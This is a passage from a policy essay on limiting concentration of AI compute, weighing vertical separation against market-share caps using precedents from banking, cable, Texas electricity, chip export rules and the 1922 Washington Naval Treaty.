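Banking offers one example of a limit on a company's own growth. From 2018 to 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, as punishment for abuses that included opening accounts without customers' permission. The bank survived, and its competitors kept growing. But this was a fixed limit on one company that had broken the law, whereas a share cap would restrict companies that had done nothing wrong.

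### How separations erode

Glass-Steagall's separation became a percentage limit, which then rose. The cable rules started with a percentage limit on a cable company's own networks, but it applied only to a system's first 75 channels, so the company never had to reserve more than 45 channels for others. It could fill 30 channels (40 percent) of a 75-channel system with its own networks, and 155 channels (78 percent) of a 200-channel system. As technology added channels, the limit weakened without anyone repealing or reinterpreting the rules.

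The AI proposals that copy Glass-Steagall could go the same way. Cloud companies already build small AI features into many products, so a regulator would soon have to decide how much AI to allow. Amazon's cloud brings in more than $100 billion a year, so even a limit of 5 percent of revenue would allow it an AI business of more than $5 billion. A 25 percent limit would allow more than $25 billion, well above Anthropic's annualised revenue at the beginning of 2026.

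Texas's separation is the only one of the three still in force, perhaps because it required less of the companies. They kept their shareholders and could keep earning money from both power plants and wires. This gave them less reason to fight the law, but it also left them with a motive to favour their own plants, so the state needs pages of rules about offices, staff and customer data. A strict separation would need fewer such rules but would give companies a stronger reason to lobby for its repeal.

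Exemptions can weaken a share cap too. Texas let a company leave some older plants out of its share if it was cutting their pollution and had held more than 27 percent of generating capacity in January 1999. Probably few companies qualified. An AI company with good lobbyists might likewise persuade legislators to exempt chips it uses for medical research or national defence.

### Power from a small share

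A Texas company that obeys the 20 percent cap can still have a lot of power over prices. Electricity is costly to store, so plants must produce nearly as much as customers are using at every moment. A supplier is called "pivotal" if the grid can't meet demand without it, even with every other plant running. Leaving aside reserves and limits on the wires, a supplier is pivotal when

its share > 1 − demand ÷ capacity

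A company with 20 percent of capacity becomes pivotal when demand passes 80 percent of what all the plants can produce, and a company with 5 percent becomes pivotal when demand passes 95 percent. In principle, a pivotal supplier can ask for almost any price the rules permit.

At least one supplier was pivotal in 90 percent of the hours with higher demand in 2024, according to the ERCOT Independent Market Monitor's *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025). How often this happens varies by region because power lines can carry only so much electricity between regions. In the North zone, some supplier was pivotal 66 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in the South. In the West, the figure rose from 8 to 50 percent in two years.

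Suppliers don't necessarily use this power. McDonald (2026) reports in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that the average cost of electricity in Texas rose 13.8 percent in 2025, while the price of natural gas rose 61 percent. The extra charges that apply when supplies run short were the lowest since Texas introduced them. If large suppliers had been holding back a lot of electricity, prices would probably have risen more, although new plants may have hidden some of the effect.

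The supply of AI compute can be just as tight. When nearly every chip is busy, a cloud company with 10 percent of the world's compute can raise its prices or decide which developer has to wait, because customers have nowhere else to go. A 25 percent cap wouldn't prevent that. However, this market power isn't a decisive lead, and new data centres can reduce it.

A supplier with a modest share of the Texas market can dominate its North zone. Similarly, a company might have 10 percent of the world's compute but half of the sites large enough to train the biggest models, which could give it a decisive lead. A regulator should therefore check shares of the largest clusters as well as shares of total compute.

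Ownership caps can also count small shareholdings. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld an FCC rule that counted a cable system towards a company's total if the company held as little as 5 percent of the voting shares in the system's owner. In a company with many shareholders, an investor with 5 percent is usually one of the two or three largest, and managers listen to it. The court also upheld a rule that counted investors who supplied more than a third of a company's capital in shares and loans combined, even if they had no votes. Both tests are much stricter than the 25 percent definition of control in Ramzanali's sample bill for AI. Alphabet's 14 percent stake in Anthropic would count under the first test if the shares carried votes, and the second could cover a chip company that lent a developer the money to buy its chips.

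### Rules for an industry that triples every year

Cable and electricity grew slowly compared with AI compute. The number of cable and satellite subscribers rose by a fifth in the eight years or so between the FCC's two calculations. Generating capacity in Texas, as the commission's staff count it, rose 15 percent in 14 months, which was unusually fast for electricity. The world's AI compute has been tripling every year.

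Old data would therefore be a much bigger problem for an AI regulator. The FCC based part of its 2008 rule on data about the survival of networks between 1984 and 2001. Those data missed the six years before the rule, when satellite's share of subscribers rose from 18 to 33 percent, and the judges thought that reason enough to doubt the result. If the world's compute tripled every year, it would grow 729-fold in six years. The FCC planned to review its cap every five years, but a compute cap would need new figures every few months.

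Texas's practice of counting plants due within 12 months wouldn't carry over well either. It makes sense for electricity because it prevents a company from hiding its growth until a plant opens, and plants under construction are a small part of the total. At the end of 2025, 16 million H100-equivalents were running, but the same rule would have counted an expected 48 million. Two-thirds of that total would have been a forecast, and every company near the cap would have had a reason to dispute it.

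One advantage of fast growth is that a company can get back under a share cap without selling anything. If a company with 30 percent of an industry stops growing, it will meet a 25 percent cap once the industry's total has risen by a fifth. That would have taken about eight years in cable television, and would take about a year and a half in Texas electricity generation at the recent pace and two months in AI. A regulator would rarely have to order an AI company to give up chips, because it could forbid the company to add any for a while. If the company had already paid for data centres that were about to open, it could rent them to someone else, as Texas lets generating companies sell the right to their plants' output.

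## Which tool would be easier to enforce?

Vertical separation would be easier to enforce than a share cap. A regulator can look up who owns Amazon's cloud business, and ownership usually doesn't change from month to month. To enforce a cap, it has to know how many chips each large actor is using and how many are running worldwide, and both numbers change constantly. But separation is easy to enforce only as a rule about ownership. If the regulator also wants to stop cloud companies from favouring one developer by contract, it has to keep reading contracts for as long as the rule lasts.

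| | Vertical separation | Share cap |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must know | Where each layer begins and ends, who owns the companies in it, what their contracts say | How many chips each large actor uses, how many run worldwide |
| How often | Once for the initial sale, then whenever owners or major contracts change | Every few months |
| Who could hide it | Companies with secret side agreements | Owners, tenants, resellers, and rivals whose chips belong in the total |
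| What it can order | Sell a business or cancel a contract | Stop adding chips, lease them out, sell them or switch them off |

One practical advantage of the cap is that the regulator needs exact figures only for the few firms near the limit. For the other firms, a reasonably accurate total of their combined compute is enough.

### Counting chips and their users

The most direct way to count compute would be a registry that records who holds each AI chip from manufacture to disposal. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry in 2024, but it remains a proposal. New chips would be fairly easy to register, since TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data,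 inspections and whistleblowers.

Reports from chip makers and cloud companies could start sooner, because these companies already count chips to bill for them. The UN board describes a system it considers technically feasible, in which developers would notify a government before a large training run and cloud companies would check for that notice before providing the chips. A share cap would need similar reports on every large rental, whatever the tenant does with it. Congress has been considering a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

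An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closest to counting compute by user. Sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule adds linked data centres together and traces customers to their ultimate parent company, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A share cap would need to do both for all large customers.

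Customer identity checks are ready now. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to methods that governments could introduce within about a year, Avellar writes that exporters can use existing software to search company filings for a buyer's hidden owners. These checks work before a sale but can't show what happens to the chips afterwards. They are therefore more useful for separation than for compute caps, because separation depends mainly on who owns or controls a company.

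### Locating chips and inspecting data centres

To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET compared timed signals with other methods, including video inspections and satellite positioning. They found that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

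Chip-tracking technology seems nearly ready. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, one of its members, privately told him that it could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. Someone with physical access to a chip might still be able to extract the secret key that identifies it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead, but have tried this only on a small scale.

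The Chip Security Act would require some way of verifying the location of exported chips within a year of becoming law. Lawmakers were negotiating over it as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed including a group of chip export bills in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But the version of the Act quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it wouldn't help to count the chips that American developers use at home.

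A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. A processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. The chips in Colossus 1 stayed in place when SpaceX rented it to Anthropic.

Electricity and satellite data are best at finding large undeclared sites. One percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be 160,000, which need roughly 130 to 230 megawatts depending on the chip. A company would struggle to hide that load from its electricity supplier. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 350 H100s, to report their energy use, with exceptions such as defence. But the reports don't show what share of the equipment is AI chips or who rents it.

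Inspectors can count the chips in person and compare them with the records. Because visits take so much labour, Avellar recommends saving them for high-risk cases. Video tours are cheaper, but a company could stage one or use AI to fake it. Rehman, who has no legal training, says inspections should be random or at very short notice, whereas the bill specifies only "periodic" ones. The main obstacle is the limited capacity of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. Its technology is outdated, and Avellar thinks that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 wouldn't fully close its resource gap. Private auditors could help, but the government has no system for accrediting them.

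Building verification into the chips is much less certain. According to the UN board, optimistic experts think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think a version that rival states could rely on is impossible. A cap on total compute could work without it, because the regulator needs to know who controls the chips and can mostly ignore what the chips are used to calculate.

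### One year under a 25 percent cap

Suppose a developer called Elm starts the year with 3.84 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, or 24 percent. It expects the world total to triple to 48 million by December and has ordered enough chips to reach 11.8 million, which would be 24.6 percent. In the summer, shortages of electrical equipment delay its rivals' data centres but not Elm's. The regulator knows Elm's compute to within 2 percent and everyone else's to within 10 percent. The table gives compute in millions of H100-equivalents.

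| Month | Elm | Everyone else, planned | Everyone else, actual | Elm's true share | Range the regulator can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.84 | 12.16 | 12.16 | 24.0% | 22.0–26.4% |
| March | 5.1 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 24.3% | 22.2–26.7% |
| June | 6.8 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 24.3% | 22.2–26.7% |
| September | 9.0 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 26.9% | 24.7–29.4% |
| December | 11.8 | 36.2 | 30.2 | 28.1% | 25.8–30.7% |

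Elm is over the cap by September, but the regulator can't prove it until later in the year. The burden of proof changes how strict the cap is. If the regulator has to prove a breach, Elm's share can reach about 27 percent, but if Elm has to prove compliance, with the same errors, its share has to stay below about 23 percent.

A firm has 25 percent of the total when it has a third as much as everyone else combined, so every three million chips that Elm's rivals fail to install lower its limit by one million. In December the others have 30.2 million, so Elm would have to switch off 1.7 million chips to get down to its limit of about 10.1 million. If it leased or sold chips to other firms instead, it would have to give up only 1.3 million, because those chips would still count towards the world total.

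Forcing Elm to sell would be excessive for such a short breach. If Elm stopped adding chips, it would comply again once everyone else together had 35.4 million, which would take about two months at recent growth rates. Switching off 1.7 million H100-equivalents for those two months would idle about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Leasing them out would be better, though tenants might insist on leases of a year or more, and the regulator would have to check that the tenants were independent of Elm.

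The regulator could avoid most of this by stepping in before the breach. It could require any firm above 20 percent to submit its data-centre contracts in advance, with a plan for leasing out new capacity if the world total fell short. Elm would probably also help with the count by finding and reporting chips that its rivals hide, since hidden chips make Elm's share look larger than it is.

### How companies could avoid each rule

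The easiest way around a share cap would be to split the compute between companies. Elm could put 15 percent of the world's chips in one company and 15 percent in another, then use all of them for a single project. A law can cover ordinary subsidiaries by counting a developer together with its affiliates. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, does this, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Two allied firms with different owners would be harder to catch. The regulator would have to look for shared staff, shared model files or a contract that lets one firm direct the other's chips.

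Thresholds also affect how companies organise their data centres. When the new export rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to assess whether the government might count them together, and whether to keep the compute that serves customers from embargoed countries separate. That is normal legal advice, but a share cap would produce far more of it because the stakes would be higher.

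Exclusive contracts would mainly be a way around vertical separation, not a share cap. Amazon could sell its Nova models, then promise their new owner priority access to its best chips for ten years in return for a share of the profits. Amazon would no longer own a model developer, but it would have much the same reason to favour one. A share cap would still work because Nova's new owner would have to count those chips towards its share, whatever the terms of the contract.

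Enough undeclared chips would defeat the cap, but they would hardly matter to separation. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, although nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If each of those chips equalled an H100, they would have made up under 3 percent of the world's running compute. They also probably went to many buyers. Smuggling on that scale is a serious problem for an export ban, which aims to keep chips out altogether, but it would have little effect on a 25 percent cap. To go secretly from 25 to 35 percent, a developer would have to hide several times as many chips as were smuggled, and the power to run them.

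If either tool has exemptions, companies can weaken it by relabelling their models or chips. Under separation, a cloud company might describe a model as a minor software feature or say that it served only the company's own operations. Under a cap, a developer might register its research chips as machines for ranking advertisements. A cap could prevent this by counting all AI chips regardless of use, but a separation rule has no equivalent fix because it always has to define what belongs in each layer.

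Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that companies and states will get around any single point of control, and that the market for smuggled chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to stop it. This is a good reason to combine electricity data, supplier reports and inspections, since a company would find it hard to fool all three. It is a weaker objection to having a cap, because a cap can still work despite a little evasion.

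### What existing law allows

American merger law would let the government sue to stop OpenAI from buying Anthropic, or a cloud company from buying a developer, if the deal might substantially lessen competition. Merger law wouldn't stop either developer from renting more chips. Monopoly law covers more than mergers, but being large is legal, so the government has to show that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it through exclusionary conduct. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

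A court can break up a company that loses a monopoly case, as happened to Standard Oil in 1911, but judges are reluctant to do so. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, and in 2025 the judge declined to make the company sell Chrome. A five-year case is too slow for an industry that triples every year. A court might eventually use existing law to separate one company's cloud business from its models, but only a new statute could require that separation across the industry.

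Export law works much faster. BIS issued its November 2026 rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without seeking public comments first, and gave data centres already serving the restricted companies 90 days to obtain licences. BIS had also limited amounts of compute before, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). One exemption let exporters ship up to 26.9 million units of processing performance, or about 1,700 H100s, to a single recipient each year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The framework also limited where approved companies could put their AI computing power, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework,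 and the November rule removed most of it.

These powers concern exports, and a developer that runs American chips in Texas isn't exporting them. The government can still use the powers to put pressure on domestic companies. In 2026 it used export law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone to avoid breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. But if the government stretched export law into a general limit on how much compute an American company may use at home, it would invite a lawsuit and probably lose.

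A share cap would therefore need a new statute that sets the percentage, defines whose compute counts, and gives an agency the power to demand reports. After the rulings against the cable caps, Congress would be wise to choose the percentage itself. A separation statute would be simpler to write, and Jayapal's framework shows how to enforce it. Companies that didn't comply with their charters would be shut down, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal. A regulator might hesitate to use such a severe penalty over a disputed contract, so the statute would need smaller penalties too.

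EU law has a similar gap. The European Commission can block mergers that harm competition and act against dominant companies that abuse their position. It can order a break-up for abuse only if no less burdensome change in conduct would work equally well. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, can also cover cloud computing. If a company systematically violates that law, the Commission can impose structural remedies and temporarily ban acquisitions. This might let it separate one gatekeeper, but not a whole industry. The AI Act doesn't limit a developer's total compute, so the EU would need new legislation for a share cap as well.

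### Objections to monitoring compute

Monitoring compute could expose people's private data and companies' plans. Cloud records show who is renting chips and how their use changes, so a competitor who saw them could infer that a new model is on the way. The UN board says even a data centre's location and capacity may be strategically sensitive. A registry of the world's AI chips would also help spies and attackers choose targets.

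Nvidia has objected to tracking, arguing that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features, but the wording it quotes doesn't prohibit them. It says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. Timed location checks don't need a kill switch, so the objection applies better to systems that would shut chips down remotely.

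Sastry and colleagues, who support governing compute, warn that it can threaten privacy and concentrate power. They propose exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, using technology that protects privacy, and imposing controls in advance only where the risk justifies it. They would also periodically review which chips the rules cover and add substantive and procedural safeguards.

A share cap could follow most of these guardrails easily. Universities and small companies would never come near 25 percent, so they wouldn't have to report individually. The regulator would need chip counts and the names of large tenants, but not their data, models or customers' conversations. It would need more information if the cap had a separate limit for a developer's own research, because auditors would then have to distinguish the developer's work from its customers'. Vertical separation needs less technical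 monitoring than either version of the cap, though its inspectors would see confidential prices and contracts.

Privacy technology does little about the concentration of power. An agency that decides whether Elm may open a data centre could favour a developer with friends in government, or threaten an inspection to get something else it wanted. Published percentages, independent audits and quick appeals to a court would make such abuse harder. Appeals would have to be very quick, because if the industry tripled while a developer waited a year for a ruling, the developer could lose two-thirds of its share even if it won.

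## Can a share cap bind states as well as firms?

A share cap could bind a state only with that state's consent. A court can order a company like Elm to stop adding chips, but nobody could enforce such an order against the United States or China. A cap on firms alone would be easier to adopt, but it would leave most of the world's compute in the United States. The country has about three-quarters of it, and its export policy aims to keep that lead.

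### How much compute each country has

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent in October 2025, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. These shares are based on Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, which then covered 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. Those figures add up to about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the 16 million that were probably running two months later. The percentages therefore describe a sample, and China's would be too low if its operators disclose less than American ones.

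Data on ownership also show a large American lead. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the compute tracked by Epoch AI, though some of their data centres are abroad.

The largest data centres differ even more in compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The paper identifies only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

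The estimate is based on satellite images. The number and size of the cooling units on a roof show how much heat a building can remove, and therefore roughly how much computing equipment it can run. Huawei's sales figures then suggested the mix of chips inside, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

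One site is weak evidence about a whole country, since China could have many medium-sized ones. Chip production is a better guide to the next few years. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei is held back by a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

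China's share looks larger if it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the South China Morning Post, puts these at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with 2.8 million forecast for the end of 2027. By comparison, Huawei's total 910C sales by March 2026 came to about 690,000. The forecast predates the November 2026 US rule on remote access, which may well prevent much of that growth.

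### An equal cap on every country

Under a 25 percent cap on firms, four American companies could own every AI chip in the world. Google, the largest owner, has only about 25 percent now, so the cap would do little to reduce the American share.

Suppose governments instead agreed that no country could have more than a fraction c of the world's compute. A country's limit would then depend on what all the others have:

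largest permitted holding = everyone else's compute × c ÷ (1 − c)

If the United States has 75 of the world's 100 units of compute, it could comply with a share cap by transferring compute to other countries, switching some off, or adding none until growth elsewhere brought its share down to the cap. The table assumes that other countries' compute triples each year.

| Cap on each country | US compute to transfer | Or US compute to switch off | Or time without US growth |
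|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 units (20%) | 37.5 units (50%) | 0.6 years |
| 50% | 25 units (33%) | 50 units (67%) | 1 year |
| 25% | 50 units (67%) | 66.7 units (89%) | 2 years |

The 25 percent cap would be harder to meet than the table suggests, because China would soon reach it too. If the United States stayed at 75 units and China grew to 75, the remaining countries would need 150 units between them, up from 10 today. That would take about two and a half years even if their compute tripled every year, and few of them have the money or electricity to grow that fast.

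A cap of 50 percent is more plausible, but the United States would still have to stop building for a year or give up a third of its compute. China could accept the same cap without immediately having to do either. A cap based on present holdings would instead disadvantage China, which would have to accept a fifth of the American total indefinitely. Treaties that limit everyone's training runs to the same fixed size, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, avoid this argument about ratios.

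### Inspection and retaliation

The law can require a company to admit inspectors, but a state can declare a data centre a military secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like customer identity checks. Satellite images leave a lot of doubt. The high end of the estimated range for Horinger is about four times the low end, compared with 1.7 times for OpenAI.

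Electricity use would be a misleading measure of compute without information about the chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of computing equipment, compared with about 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200. An inspector who assumed Horinger used American chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two and a half. Each side would probably have to let the other's inspectors count its chips, including in data centres where American companies keep their most valuable trade secrets.

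States can also retaliate against whoever tries to enforce the cap. America's strongest threat is to withhold chips, but this works less well against a government that wants its companies to stop buying them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes contradictory rules on Nvidia's H200. American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

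Losing access to Nvidia chips would still hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot got most of its access through data centres outside China, Parekh writes, citing The Information. It has abandoned a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine months if Chinese developers also lost the ability to distil American models. So withholding chips can slow a rival, but it may also convince the rival's government that it needs its own supply and shouldn't sign any agreement that limits it.

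### Whether private compute belongs in a state's total

A government can take control of private data centres in its territory, or tell their owners how to use them. The export order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026 was a mild example. A cap on states that counted only government-owned chips would therefore miss nearly all the compute a government could use in a crisis.

But the 75 percent of compute located in the United States belongs to companies that compete with each other and sometimes sue the government. The government can't currently order OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to put all their chips into one project. Counting their compute as the government's would exaggerate the government's power today, but leaving it out would ignore how quickly the government could gain control of that compute in a war.

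The best solution is probably to keep two counts. One would assign all public and private compute in a country to that country. The other would assign compute to the company or public body that directs it. A government laboratory's compute would appear in both, because otherwise a state could cap its companies at 25 percent and build a larger share itself.

Rented chips should also be counted differently for firms and for states. A cap on firms should count them toward the tenant's share, but for states location is the better test, because the host government can switch the chips off or seize them. Moonshot could train on chips in Southeast Asia for as long as other governments allowed it, but China couldn't have relied on those chips in a conflict with the United States. The location test is also flawed, because it would count data centres full of American chips toward Malaysia's share even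 though Malaysia may have little ability to run them without American help.

### Percentages in American export rules

The Biden administration's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have given most countries a compute quota. The United States could sell freely to 18 close allies and would normally refuse sales to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Every other country could receive about 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with Washington, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Small orders and those from specially approved companies didn't count towards the quota.

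BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set the quota at 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

The same rule used percentages to limit where approved cloud companies could put their chips. A company from the United States or an allied country could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in India.

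These percentages applied to each company's own total, so they wouldn't have limited a company's size or required a count of everyone else's chips. But BIS had already drafted some of the provisions that a share cap needs. The rule counted the chips of parent companies and subsidiaries together and required an inventory of every facility twice a year.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the month the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies to start complying, so nobody learned how well it would have worked.

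In January 2026 the Trump administration tied sales of advanced chips in China to sales in the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to show that the total processing performance of the chips they sent to China and Macau was at most 50 percent of the total they had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Shipments are counted separately for each product, starting with its first American sale. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s in the United States, it could send one million to China, which would then have a third of the two countries' combined purchases.

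The 50 percent limit would keep China further behind than the percentage alone implies, because American customers also get newer chips that China cannot buy. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities didn't exceed America's. But the rule limits American exports, not China's share of compute, because it doesn't count Chinese chips or compute rented abroad.

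The limit could still have made a large difference to how many chips China received. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Under the limit, Nvidia would first have had to ship six million H200s to American customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold only 4.3 million Hopper chips of all kinds worldwide by October 2025, and most customers were moving on to Blackwell. China would therefore probably have received far fewer than three million.

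The administration also imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The H200s bound for China had to be tested in an American laboratory, so chips made in Taiwan would probably have incurred the duty on the way.

The 50 percent limit now has little left to restrict. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was halting sales to China, Parekh reports. The remote-access rule took effect two days later. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned companies.

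Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). That information would be useful for a cap on states. But the United States imposed all these limits on others and accepted none on its own total compute. The limits therefore show what a country that controls the chip supply can do, but very little about what rivals would agree to.

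### Battleships in the ratio 5:5:3

Rival states agreed on shares of a major weapon in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of battleships that they could hardly afford. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap 30 finished and unfinished American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) if the others made cuts too. Five powers then agreed to limit the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships.

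| Navy | Capital ships, in tons | Share of the five navies' total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 31% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 31% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18% |
| France | 175,000 | 10% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10% |

The negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had to define a ton, much as a compute treaty would have to define an H100-equivalent. They chose the weight of a ship ready for sea, without its fuel or reserve water for the boilers. They limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and paused most construction for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

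Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and knew it would settle for 60, so Hughes held out. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer near home despite its smaller fleet. The weaker side in a compute treaty would likewise want something in return for accepting a lower share, such as guaranteed access to chips or inspections of the leader's laboratories.

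The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Navies were soon competing to build cruisers of that size, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded it. A conference in 1927 failed to stop the competition, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on total limits for cruisers and other smaller warships until 1930. A compute treaty that limited only training clusters would invite the same competition in inference chips.

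Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The next year, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Even without inspections, the treaty had limited competition in battleships between rivals for more than a decade.

A compute treaty would have less time to work. The naval limits were fixed amounts in an agreed ratio, so each navy could comply without knowing the size of the others. Fixed amounts of compute would soon be out of date, and percentage limits would require constantly counting everyone's chips. Two years' notice would be far too long for a country worried about falling behind, since the industry could grow ninefold in that time. New data centres take a year or more to build, though, so a state that left would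 give its rivals some warning.

### Pooling compute among middle powers

Countries outside the United States and China could also try to build up their own compute. In a plan published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but not enough to keep up alone. They would pool compute, researchers and data to develop frontier models, following precedents such as Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. Members would no longer have to choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind without them.

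The main objection to the plan is its small scale. It depends on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those were Blackwell chips, they would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in November 2026. If the world's compute keeps tripling, that will be under 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2027. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the earlier formula for a follower's lag puts the partnership about a year behind a developer with 11 percent of the world's compute.

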